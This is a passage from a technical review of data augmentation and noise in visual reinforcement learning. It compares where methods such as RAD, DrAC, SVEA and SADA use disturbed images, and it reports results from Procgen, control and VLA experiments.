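The same researchers also produced activation maps with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions whose features most affect the network's output. They scaled each map to sum to one and calculated its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is lower the more the map concentrates on a few places.

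| | Seen background | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.77 | 3.54 |
| PPO with random convolution | 2.28 | 2.44 |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.54 corresponds to an even spread over about 34 map cells, and 2.44 to about 11. On a new background, the ordinary agent's map scatters, while the other agent's barely changes.

### What attention maps can show

A map can have low entropy and still highlight the wrong thing, because entropy measures how concentrated the map is but not where. The *Sonic* agents described earlier had maps that picked out the timer, and such maps have low entropy. Lee and colleagues do show example frames in which their agent's map covers obstacles and coins.

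Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce saliency maps that depend on neither the trained model nor the data, and that judging maps by eye can mislead. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined a well-known interpretation of reinforcement learning agents that play *Breakout*, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Observers had concluded that the agent aims at tunnels through the wall because the map lights up around them. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, and in another test the ball and paddle as well, the bright region did not follow the tunnel.

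They also collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They recommend treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing each one by changing the game itself. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes earlier uses of saliency maps on agents as mainly exploratory, and tries to make them more systematic.

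Blacking out the scoreboard in *Sonic* provided stronger evidence than the maps that prompted the test, because the researchers removed a suspected cue and measured the result. Changing the backgrounds in CoinRun is the same kind of test. The entropy figures are best read as a description of what accompanies the better performance.

### Do convolutional networks prefer texture?

One reason Lee and colleagues gave for their classification test was that convolutional networks favour texture and colour over shape. The claim goes back to Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and compared how people and networks classified the images. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared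 with 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

Geirhos and colleagues then retrained the network on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. This illustrates the invariance argument, since the random styles scrambled texture but left outlines mostly intact. The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the share of images with the correct label among its top five guesses fell from 92.9% to 82.6%.

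The preference for texture seems to come mostly from the training images, not from convolution itself. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on large letters built out of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Augmentation had a large effect on networks trained on ImageNet. Random cropping, a standard practice, strengthened the preference for texture, probably because a crop often cuts up an object's outline but leaves its texture whole.

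Hermann and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50 gave shape answers 19.5% of the time. On its own, cutout raised this to 21.4%, colour distortion to 25.8% and Gaussian noise to 30.7%. This order agrees with the toy calculations, in which masking leaves texture in view and noise hides fine detail. Combining colour distortion, blur and noise gave 36.1%. Milder cropping, more frequent augmentation and longer training raised the figure to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

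In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original measurement. They point out that the hybrid images spread the second object's texture across the background as well, which gives it far more area than the shape. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first objection, because removing the background texture substantially raised the shape scores across 86 networks.

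Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts. On the 6 × 6 shuffle, people kept 76% and the same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%. They conclude that networks with basic training depend mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel rim. But smoothing leaves some texture, so the 80% may understate how much the network relied on it.

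A newer test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar answer, using objects and textures that people recognise easily and showing them separately. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. In the same test, training with distorted textures shifted networks towards shape. Training with mixed or partly masked images did too, and it also made the networks more sensitive to both shape and texture. This increased sensitivity to both is what we would expect if masking makes networks rely on more cues.

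The argument for augmentation requires only that some texture or colour happens to predict the right action in training, not that networks have a built-in bias toward texture. The toy agent relied entirely on colour, and it had no convolutions. The dispute over texture bias matters more for estimating how much augmentation will help. If a network already relies mainly on local shape, scrambling textures will help less, and a wide filter that damages small shapes could do more harm than good. However, all these measurements come from photo classifiers, and an agent trained from reward on a few similar-looking levels may behave differently.

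### Other explanations of the benefit

Some augmentations help even when the task's appearance doesn't change. The clearest case is random shift, which greatly speeds up learning in the original scene on the DeepMind Control Suite, even though ignoring small shifts should be of little use there because the camera is fixed relative to the agent's body.

**Smoother gradients.** In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to run while randomly shifting its input images, then stopped the shifts after 500,000 steps. Its performance, if anything, improved slightly afterwards, while an agent trained without shifts made no consistent progress. The shifts therefore had their effect early in training.

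Cetin and colleagues propose that shifting the input helps by keeping the critic from memorising its own errors. In the algorithms they studied, the critic learns from stored experience, and its training target is the reward plus its own estimate of the rewards that follow. Early on, rewards are small and those estimates are mostly random, so a flexible convolutional network can memorise the errors in them. To demonstrate this, they trained critics on 15,000 steps of random behaviour. The critic trained without shifts had a tenth of the training error of the one trained with shifts, but the actor that learned from it earned a return of 9.2, compared with 86.5 for the actor trained with shifts.

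In the failing network, the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, differed abruptly between neighbouring positions in the feature maps. Random shifts move the image slightly from one example to the next, so these differences partly cancel out. Cetin and colleagues then built A-LIX, a layer that smooths the gradients directly by randomly mixing each feature with its neighbours. Without any image augmentation, it outperformed the leading shift-based method on a set of 15 control tasks.

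This smoothing differs from Bishop's penalty, which limits how strongly the output reacts to a change in a pixel. The networks trained with shifts did react less to small input changes, but Cetin and colleagues regard that as a by-product of stable features, not the cause of the improvement.

In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute the benefit of augmentation to plasticity, a network's capacity to go on learning from new data. One known remedy for lost plasticity is to periodically reset the network's last layers to random weights. Resets helped considerably when the agent trained without augmentation, but with augmentation they added little and sometimes did harm, which suggests that agents trained with augmentation had lost little plasticity. Augmentation alone also worked better than resets alone.

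Ma and colleagues traced the problem to the critic by measuring the share of active neurons, those with an output above zero. Augmentation kept this share high in the critic and hardly changed it in the actor or in the layers that process the image. The researchers also replaced those image layers with a frozen network already trained on photographs. Augmentation still helped by a wide margin, although the frozen layers could not have learned any new invariance. Switching augmentation off once the critic had recovered did no damage, but an agent that had begun without it did not recover when augmentation was added late.

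Both accounts explain faster learning in the scene where the agent trains, and they fit the evidence on random shift better than invariance does, but they do not explain the results on new backgrounds. In the single-level CoinRun test, ordinary PPO already succeeded in every attempt on the training background, so random convolution had no learning failure to fix there, and its advantage appeared only when the background changed. PPO also discards its experience after a few passes, whereas both accounts concern algorithms that reuse stored experience many times. An augmentation may well both speed up learning and improve performance on new backgrounds, so a higher score in the training scene is weak evidence that the agent has learned to ignore appearances.

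### When the argument fails

The same pressure that removes a misleading cue will also remove a necessary one. Suppose colour is the toy agent's only useful cue and shape is uninformative. If the disturbance scrambles colour in every image, the best weight on colour is zero and the agent can only guess. If one image in ten stays clean, the best weight is 0.1. That is enough to choose correctly on clean images, but other randomness in real training could easily drown out such a faint signal. Raising the share of clean images, as Lee and colleagues suggest for colour-dependent tasks, should therefore help.

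Their own test of such a task, the level with a gold and a silver coin, was undemanding because the coins never moved. On new backgrounds, the agent with random convolution clearly outperformed ordinary PPO. Swapping the two coins would have shown whether the random-convolution agent could still tell gold from silver.

Tasks that depend on colour or texture are not unusual. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour from medical images substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets they tried, as did smoothing away texture in satellite images. A random filter would therefore be a poor choice for an agent that has to judge tissue by its stain or fields by their texture.

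The opposite failure occurs when a misleading cue survives the disturbance. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent that reached the maximum score in a game with a ball and two paddles. It had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, whose position normally matches the ball's. An agent that does this misses the ball when the opponent moves differently. Recolouring the screen or adding noise leaves both paddles where they were, so the shortcut works as well as before. Masking would sometimes hide the opponent's paddle, but it would hide the ball just as often.

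## Where in the learning algorithm should the disturbed image go?

A disturbed image is safest in a loss that compares the agent's outputs on the disturbed and clean versions. Training is more likely to fail when the disturbed image replaces the clean one in PPO's probability ratio or in Q-learning's training targets. Published designs differ mainly in which of these inputs they keep clean.

### PPO's ratio

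PPO measures how far the actor has moved with the ratio

ρ = π_new(*a*|*o*) / π_old(*a*|*o*).

The denominator is the probability of action *a* when the agent gathered the experience, and the numerator is its probability now. The advantage *A* measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · *A*),

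where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Before the first update the actor hasn't changed, so every ratio should be 1.

Suppose the agent chose to jump with probability 0.5 on a clean image. The update then gives the actor a disturbed copy, on which the same network jumps with probability 0.2. The ratio is 0.4 before the agent has learned anything, and its effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

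- With *A* = +1, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.8. PPO takes the smaller one, which is unclipped, so the update makes jumping more likely on the disturbed image. Clipping stops this only at a ratio of 1.2, or a probability of 0.6. The probability can therefore triple, whereas on the clean image it could rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.
- With *A* = −1, the terms are −0.4 and −0.8. The smaller one is now the clipped term, which is constant, so its gradient is zero. The jump was a mistake, but the agent learns nothing from it.

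The pattern reverses when the disturbance makes an action more likely. If an action has probability 0.2 on the clean image and 0.5 on the disturbed one, the ratio is 2.5. A good outcome then contributes no policy gradient, while a bad one pushes the probability on the disturbed image down until it reaches 0.16.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some transformations can make the ratio arbitrarily large, and they call this direct use of disturbed images unsound, which is a little too strong. Without clipping, the average of ρ*A* over the old policy's actions is Σ π_new(*a*|*õ*) *A*(*o*, *a*), where *õ* is the disturbed image. This is the expected advantage of an agent that acts on disturbed images, which is reasonable to maximise. However, widely scattered ratios make the estimate noisy,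 and clipping discards examples according to how the disturbance happened to shift the probabilities.

The ratio starts at 1 if the agent also acts on disturbed images. The random convolution method of Lee and colleagues does this by using the same filter for playing and for the update. The agent then collects worse experience, because it chooses worse actions while it cannot yet interpret filtered images.

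### Disturbed targets in Q-learning

In Q-learning, the critic minimises (*Q*(*o*, *a*) − *y*)², with the target

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*_target(*o*′, *a*′).

Here *o*′ is the next observation, the maximum runs over the next actions *a*′, and *Q*_target is the target network, a copy of the critic. The copy is updated slowly because Q-learning easily becomes unstable when its targets fluctuate. If the algorithm also disturbs *o*′, the target changes with every random draw, even for the same experience.

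Suppose two next actions are both worth 10, and the disturbance independently moves each estimate up or down by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth. Its variance is 0.75, compared with zero for a clean image. Its average is 10.5, so the disturbance also makes the target too high. The critic learns the inflated value, the target network copies it, and the error carries over into the next round of targets.

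Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, measured the variance of targets during training with random convolution and identified this variance as a main cause of instability. They add that in many algorithms for continuous actions, the actor picks *a*′, so if it receives a disturbed *o*′, its mistakes enter the target too.

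They also describe a problem that clean targets alone do not solve, which they call over-regularisation. When the critic trains only on disturbed images and cannot fit them well, those images dominate its gradient, and its estimates for clean images also become less accurate.

### Disturbing every input

RAD, the plug-in method of Laskin and colleagues, disturbs the images and otherwise runs the standard algorithm, with no added loss. With soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns from stored experience, it disturbs the images that the actor and critic receive during updates. Laskin and colleagues mention only the current observation when describing this, but Hansen and colleagues count RAD among the methods that also disturb the next one.

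With PPO, Laskin and colleagues apply the same augmentation everywhere the observation appears in the losses. Taken literally, that description includes the denominator of PPO's probability ratio, so the ratio would start at 1. Raileanu and colleagues instead describe this method, RAD, as computing the denominator from the unaugmented image, as in the jumping example.

Direct augmentation can work well with a suitable disturbance. In Raileanu and colleagues' tests on the 16 Procgen games, RAD averaged 131% of plain PPO's return on unseen levels when they picked the best of eight augmentations for each game. Random cropping was best in half the games. But RAD fell well below plain PPO with greyscale or random convolution in the three games they examined closely.

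### Penalties for inconsistent outputs

Lee and colleagues train the actor and critic on filtered images and add a feature-matching loss,

0.002 × ‖*h*(*õ*) − *h*(*o*)‖²,

where *h* stands for the features in the network's last hidden layer. The small weight fits the earlier finding that the agent was almost as consistent without this term. At test time, the method averages the actor's output over ten random filters, so the disturbance remains part of the finished agent.

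Raileanu and colleagues instead leave PPO's own loss entirely clean. Their method, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), maximises

*J*_PPO − α(*G*_π + *G*_V).

The actor's penalty *G*_π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities on the two images, Σ π(*a*|*o*) log(π(*a*|*o*)/π(*a*|*õ*)). It is zero when the probabilities are equal. The critic's penalty *G*_V is (*V*(*o*) − *V*(*õ*))², where *V* is the critic's estimate of future reward.

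In the jumping example, where the only other action is waiting, *G*_π is 0.22. The penalty brings the two sets of probabilities closer together whether the jump turned out well or badly. PPO still computes its ratio from the clean image, so the ratio starts at 1 and clipping works as intended.

| Procgen, best augmentation for each game | Return on unseen levels (PPO = 100) |
|---|---|
| Direct augmentation (RAD) | 131.3 |
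| Penalty on the critic only | 115.4 |
| Penalty on the actor only | 126.6 |
| Penalties on both (DrAC) | 138.1 |

These are averages over ten runs, with a spread of about 10 points, so DrAC's lead over RAD is uncertain. The penalties have a clearer advantage when the disturbances are strong. In the three games where RAD failed with greyscale and random convolution, DrAC with the same augmentations matched or beat plain PPO.

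The penalties make the agent only somewhat more invariant. On Procgen frames that differed only in background, cycle-consistency was 20.5% for PPO, 24.4% for RAD and 27.7% for a version of DrAC that chose its augmentation automatically.

### Clean targets, with two views for the critic

Hansen and colleagues call their method SVEA, short for stabilised Q-value estimation under augmentation. It computes the target *y* from a clean next observation and trains the critic to reach that target from both versions of the current one:

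½(*Q*(*o*, *a*) − *y*)² + ½(*Q*(*õ*, *a*) − *y*)².

This loss already contains a consistency penalty. If *Q̄* is the average of the two estimates, it equals

(*Q̄* − *y*)² + ¼(*Q*(*o*, *a*) − *Q*(*õ*, *a*))².

The first term is ordinary learning, and the second grows when the critic values the two images differently.

The actor trains only on clean images. It benefits from the disturbance indirectly because it shares the critic's image-processing layers, which only the critic's loss updates.

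Hansen and colleagues tested this with random convolution on a simulated robot arm. In the table, the number before each arrow is the success rate in the training scene, and the number after it is the success rate in 25 scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

| | Reach a mark | Follow a moving mark | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convolution | 100% → 60% | 100% → 69% | 76% → 26% |
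| Convolution on every input | 59% → 77% | 60% → 89% | 13% → 12% |
| SVEA | 100% → 89% | 100% → 96% | 72% → 48% |

On the two easier tasks, convolution on every input helped in new scenes but hurt performance in the training scene. Hansen and colleagues suspect this happened because the agent had trained only on filtered images. On the pushing task, the agent barely learned. SVEA kept most of the benefit in new scenes and lost almost no performance in the training scene. Across six augmentations and five control tasks, it also learned faster than direct augmentation in 27 of 30 comparisons.

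SVEA never trains its actor on disturbed images, so the actor's own layers may receive unfamiliar features at test time if the shared layers are not perfectly invariant. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) address this in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* with SADA, which trains both the actor and the critic on a mixture of clean and disturbed images but keeps the critic's targets clean. They found this more effective than disturbing only the critic's images.

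SADA avoids PPO's ratio problem because its actor update contains no ratio. The actor proposes a new action for the image and the critic scores it, so the update doesn't use the probability of an old action.

### Noise in updates but not in rollouts

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, studied a related problem with noise inside the network. One source was dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. The other was an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they carry about the image.

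Noise in the image can harm a PPO agent in three ways. During rollouts, it can cause a bad action that ends the episode before the agent reaches later rewards. It also makes PPO's probability ratio more variable, because the numerator and denominator are computed with different noise. Finally, a noisy critic makes the updates of both actor and critic more variable.

Selective noise injection switches the noise off during rollouts and in the critic. The actor's update is a weighted mixture,

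λ · *G*(clean actor) + (1 − λ) · *G*(noisy actor),

where *G* is the usual policy gradient. The noisy part still divides a noisy probability by a clean one, so it keeps the ratio problem at a lower weight.

The best mixture depends on how much the noise changes the actor's output. In CoinRun, the information bottleneck did better with λ = 0.5 than with λ = 1, which removes the noisy part, while dropout did better with λ = 1. Igl and colleagues found that dropout moved the noisy policy much further from the policy that gathered the experience, which would explain the difference. The same reasoning should apply to images, where mild noise could safely contribute more to the actor's update than a random filter could.

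The table compares where each design uses disturbed images. For selective noise injection, "disturbed" refers to noise inside the network.

| Method | Rollouts | Actor update | Critic update | Critic's targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD with soft actor-critic | clean | disturbed | disturbed | disturbed |
| Random convolution with feature matching | mostly disturbed | mostly disturbed | mostly disturbed | mostly disturbed |
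| DrAC | clean | clean, plus penalty | clean, plus penalty | clean |
| SVEA | clean | clean | both | clean |
| SADA | clean | both | both | clean |
| Selective noise injection | clean | both | clean | clean |

### During training or afterwards?

A further option is to separate invariance from reward learning. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs. They freeze a snapshot of the agent and train the current network to reproduce the snapshot's response to each clean image twice, once from the clean image and once from its disturbed copy:

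*L* = *D*(old(*o*), new(*o*)) + *D*(old(*o*), new(*õ*)).

*D* is the KL divergence between the action probabilities plus the squared difference between the value estimates. The first term preserves the agent's existing behavior, and the second extends it to disturbed images. DrAC's penalties would not work alone, because an agent that gave the same output for every image would reduce them to zero.

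Ko and Ok tried two schedules for distillation. InDA distils after every five rounds of ordinary PPO. ExDA runs PPO without augmentation for 20 million steps, then distils on half a million observations.

They tested both with random convolution on Procgen levels with unseen backgrounds. The scores are averages over games, relative to plain PPO.

| | Three games, varied training backgrounds | Seven games, one training background |
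|---|---|---|
| Direct augmentation (RAD) | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Feature matching | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| DrAC | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| InDA | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| ExDA | 1.00 | 2.11 |

With varied backgrounds, InDA's gain of 8% is modest, and most of it comes from one game, *Jumper*. With a single background, the gains are much larger, though here too one game matters a lot. In *Climber*, PPO scored 1.97 and ExDA 8.11. Without *Climber*, ExDA's average would be about 1.78. (Ko and Ok's summary gives direct augmentation 1.08 in the seven games, but their game-by-game scores average 1.04.)

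The better schedule depends on whether the disturbance helps or hinders learning in the training environment. With varied backgrounds, random convolution helped, and InDA's average training score was 7% above PPO's. With one background, it hindered learning, and InDA reached only 88% of PPO's training score, while ExDA reached 98%.

In the maze game *Heist*, training scores on a single background were 9.0 for PPO, 8.72 for ExDA and 5.15 for InDA. On unseen backgrounds, ExDA scored 8.15. An ordinary PPO agent trained on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53 on those same backgrounds. Learning the task on one background and adding invariance later therefore worked better here than learning both together.

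Distilling early and then stopping is less reliable because further reward learning can erase the invariance. In *Chaser*, with random cropping, the agent's responses to clean and disturbed images diverged again after distillation stopped. Ko and Ok note that early augmentation can be enough in image classification, and they attribute the difference to the changing data and objectives in reinforcement learning.

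Late distillation is also faster and less affected by a bad augmentation. With random convolution on the same hardware, ExDA took seven hours and InDA took 18. When the researchers deliberately used an all-black image as the disturbed copy, DrAC scored 1.49 in *Chaser*, compared with 5.1 for ExDA and 5.63 for plain PPO.

### What is proved about distilling afterwards

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how far a distilled agent can fall short of the best possible return in unseen environments. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

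*K*(κ*C*₁ + *C*₂/√*N*).

*N* is the number of separately trained student networks whose outputs the agent averages. κ measures how poorly the transformations seen in training cover those that may occur in testing. *K*, *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the task, the networks and the data. The bound therefore shrinks as the agent uses more students and as the training data covers more transformations.

The main example is a simulated arm that must reach a goal from different shoulder positions on a circle around the goal. For rotations in a plane, κ is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the largest possible angle between a test position and the nearest training position.

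| Training positions | κ | Return in training | Return at new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Averaging more students also helped. With four training positions, the return at new positions rose from 0.78 for one student to 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred.

The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, an original agent that is already optimal in training, and transformations that preserve distances exactly, as rotations do. Random convolutions preserve distances only roughly, so the theorem does not cover them, and none of the experiments used them. The experiments do support distilling on varied data, even where the assumptions fail. In a grid world of four rooms, ten students trained on varied data did significantly better in new layouts than the PPO agent they had copied, using about 12% more environment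 steps.

Weltevrede and colleagues start each student from random weights. Ko and Ok found that restarting this way often lowered test scores, so they continue training the original network instead. They attribute the drop to the limited variety of their distillation data, which fits the theorem's emphasis on coverage.

### Large pretrained robot models

Grooten and Vanschoren, in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested where to use the disturbed image when training two vision-language-action (VLA) models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. Each model has a pretrained vision-language network (the backbone) and an action head that turns the backbone's features into robot movements. After both models had learned from demonstrations, the researchers trained them further with PPO for up to 300 rounds on ten simulated tabletop tasks.

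The robot always acted on clean images. The disturbance, applied only during updates, was random overlay, an equal blend of the camera image and an unrelated picture. In the critic-only runs, the critic learned from both clean and disturbed images, with equal weight on the two losses, as in SVEA. In the runs that disturbed images for both the actor and the critic, updates used only disturbed images. The unseen score is the average success over five kinds of visual change in LIBERO-Plus.

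| Disturbed during updates | π0.5, training tasks | π0.5, unseen | GR00T, training tasks | GR00T, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| Critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 66.0% |
| Actor only | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Disturbing the actor's images destroyed skills the models already had. Before PPO, π0.5 completed 78.8% of the training tasks and GR00T 42.0%. The researchers stopped three of the four collapsing runs after 100 rounds.

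The ratio problem is a likely cause. Grooten and Vanschoren pass over each batch only once to keep the policy close to the one that gathered the data. With disturbed actor images, the share of clipped updates and the distance the policy moved in each update still rose. The action format may make this worse, because each ratio covers a chunk of five consecutive actions. If the disturbance cuts each action's probability to 0.8 of its clean value, the chunk's ratio is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

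The benefit of disturbing only the critic's images is harder to explain. In SVEA, the critic improves the visual features that the actor uses. Grooten and Vanschoren froze the backbone, so their critic could influence the actor only through the advantages. They argue that a critic trained on disturbed images estimates advantages more robustly and that this accounts for the gain, but they did not test this mechanism separately. They expect a larger benefit with a trainable backbone.

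The gain is less certain than the collapse. Each configuration had only one training seed. Evaluating the same π0.5 checkpoint twice changed the unseen score by just 0.06 points, but that does not measure how much a second training run would differ. Most of π0.5's improvement was in tests with sensor noise or a moved camera, and on both, the model trained without augmentation was ahead through the middle of training, by as much as 12 points at round 200. The collapse was very large and occurred in all four runs with disturbed actor images. GR00T's unchanged average may be due to the choice of disturbance, since random shift on the critic's images raised the average to 76.0%.

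### Why the result differs from small networks

Grooten and Vanschoren present their finding as the opposite of Almuzairee and colleagues' result, in which disturbing the actor's images helped. But the two studies differ in more than network size. Almuzairee and colleagues' method, SADA, has no probability ratio, so we can't infer from its success with a disturbed actor how PPO will behave. Raileanu and colleagues did use PPO, and their penalty on the actor helped more than the one on the critic, but they kept disturbed images out of the ratio. The closest match among small networks is RAD with PPO, which also did badly under strong disturbances.

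Pretraining and the frozen backbone could still matter. A small network trained from scratch can adjust its first layers to cancel the effect of a disturbance, but those layers were frozen in the VLA models, so the action head had to use whatever features the backbone produced from a blended image. The VLA models also started with a working policy, which large, misdirected updates could damage, while a small network early in training has learned little that could be damaged.

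Separating these explanations would require training the same VLA model either with disturbed images for the actor but no ratio, or with a DrAC-style penalty and a clean ratio. Repeating the actor test with a milder disturbance would also help, since Grooten and Vanschoren varied the strength only for the critic.

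## How much do noise and masking help on their own?

Weak noise often helps a little, while strong noise can stop an agent from learning at all. The effect of masking depends on what the mask covers. Blanking random blocks or readings often hurts, because it sometimes removes information the agent needs. Gentler masking has worked better, either by removing a little detail from the whole image or by training a network to choose what to hide. Most of the noise experiments below used agents that did not take images as input.

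### Noise on numerical readings

In simulated robot tasks, the agent can observe a state vector, which is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. *S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021) adds noise to state vectors in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. It makes two noisy copies of each state and averages the critic's estimates over them. It does the same for the next state, which is used to compute the training target. The actor trains on states without added noise.

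The noise was tiny, with a range of ±0.0003 for uniform noise and a standard deviation of 0.0003 for Gaussian noise. The table shows normalised scores, averaged over five runs, for three simulated robots with four datasets each.

| Change to the state vector | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Gaussian noise | 61 |
| Uniform noise | 60 |
| Random scaling | 52 |
| One reading set to zero | 45 |

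Sinha and colleagues also tried nudging each state in the direction that most affects the critic's training objective. This added only about one point here, but it raised the average success rate from 56% to 67% on five tasks with a simulated robot arm.

On the same arm tasks, noise helped only within a narrow range. Without noise, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on average. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised this to 54%, and 0.001 gave 52%, but 0.01 lowered it to 32%. Sinha and colleagues explain that slightly changing a joint angle gives a position the robot could really be in, with almost the same reward, while a larger change gives a different situation to which the recorded reward no longer applies.

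Khraishi and Okhrati also used state vectors, but their agents gathered their own experience. They added noise to the simulator's readings before the agents received them, so the agents both acted on and learned from noisy readings. They then tested the agents without noise. They used five simulated robots and three algorithms: PPO, soft actor-critic, and TD3, another algorithm that learns from stored experience.

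Uniform noise of ±0.001 helped somewhat. With noise at half of the time steps, TD3 improved on all five robots, by 5.6% on average. PPO did best with noise at every step. It improved on four of the five robots, and its average gain was 8.2%, though the effect varied widely between robots.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks, because Khraishi and Okhrati compared 90 settings for each algorithm. A setting passed if it matched or beat the noise-free agent on at least four of the five robots. If every comparison were a coin flip, about 17 of the 90 would pass by luck. With soft actor-critic 20 passed, with PPO five and with TD3 four. The best evidence for weak uniform noise is that it passed at five of the six noise rates with soft actor-critic. But all of those comparisons use the same noise-free runs, some of which went badly. On the humanoid robot, the noise-free agent averaged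 4,072 with a standard deviation of 1,913, so almost any setting whose runs all succeeded would have beaten it.

The harm from strong noise is much clearer. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cut TD3's return by a third on average when it affected only one step in a hundred, and by 92% when it affected every step.

### An imitation agent in a video game

*Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning* (Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to copy human players instead of learning from reward. The agent had to cross a city, press a button and enter a building before its door closed. It received numbers, such as the direction of the goal, and a small 3D map with a code for the type of object in each cell. The researchers recorded 78 human attempts, then tested the agents in four versions of the city with a moved building and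 extra obstacles.

They report success relative to an agent trained without augmentation, so 1 means no effect.

| Augmentation | Relative success |
|---|---|
| Random scaling | 1.27 |
| Three numerical readings set to zero | 1.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.25 |
| Uniform noise | 1.02 |
| Twelve category codes set to zero | 0.50 |

Each figure averages all the tested models that included the augmentation, either alone or with one or two others, so it does not isolate that augmentation's effect. The researchers also tested only 39 of their 228 models: 19 that did best in the original city and 20 that did poorly there.

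The gap between Gaussian and uniform noise may come from the strength of the noise or the augmentations used with it, rather than the type of noise. Yadgaroff and colleagues tried four strengths of Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 0.00003 to 0.03, but only one range of uniform noise, ±0.0003. In the offline experiments, where the two kinds had similar strengths, their scores were almost the same.

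None of these three studies used images or changed the appearance of a task, and their noise ranges don't carry over to pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so rounding would usually erase it. The pixel noise of ±0.2 in the earlier example is more than 600 times larger.

### Noise on images in vision-language models

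*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) added noise to images. It trained Qwen2.5-VL, a pretrained vision-language model that answers written questions about pictures, on 2,100 geometry problems. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), resembles PPO but has no critic. The model writes several answers to each question, and the advantage of an answer is

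*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group of answers. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio.

NoisyRollout has the model write six answers from the clean image and six from a copy with Gaussian noise, and puts all twelve in one group. The update computes every answer's probability given the clean image, in both the numerator and the denominator of the probability ratio, so the ratio starts at 1 even for answers that came from the noisy copy. By contrast, the VLA models that collapsed under disturbed actor images used clean images for rollouts and disturbed images for updates.

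Suppose four of the six clean answers are correct, but only one of the six noisy ones. Among the clean answers alone, a correct answer would have an advantage of 0.71 and a wrong one −1.41. In the combined group, the advantages are 1.18 and −0.85, so correct answers get more credit. The effect is larger when all six clean answers are correct. On their own, they would all have zero advantage because every reward equals the mean, so the model would learn nothing from them. When the group also includes wrong answers from the noisy copy, the update makes the correct answers more likely and the misreadings less likely.

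The model might rarely write some of its noisy-image answers when given the clean image, and the ratio does not correct for that. As training continues, this mismatch can make updates unstable, so Liu and colleagues gradually reduce the noise. The table shows accuracy for different starting noise strengths, on the paper's own scale.

| Starting noise | New geometry problems | Average of five other benchmarks |
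|---|---|---|
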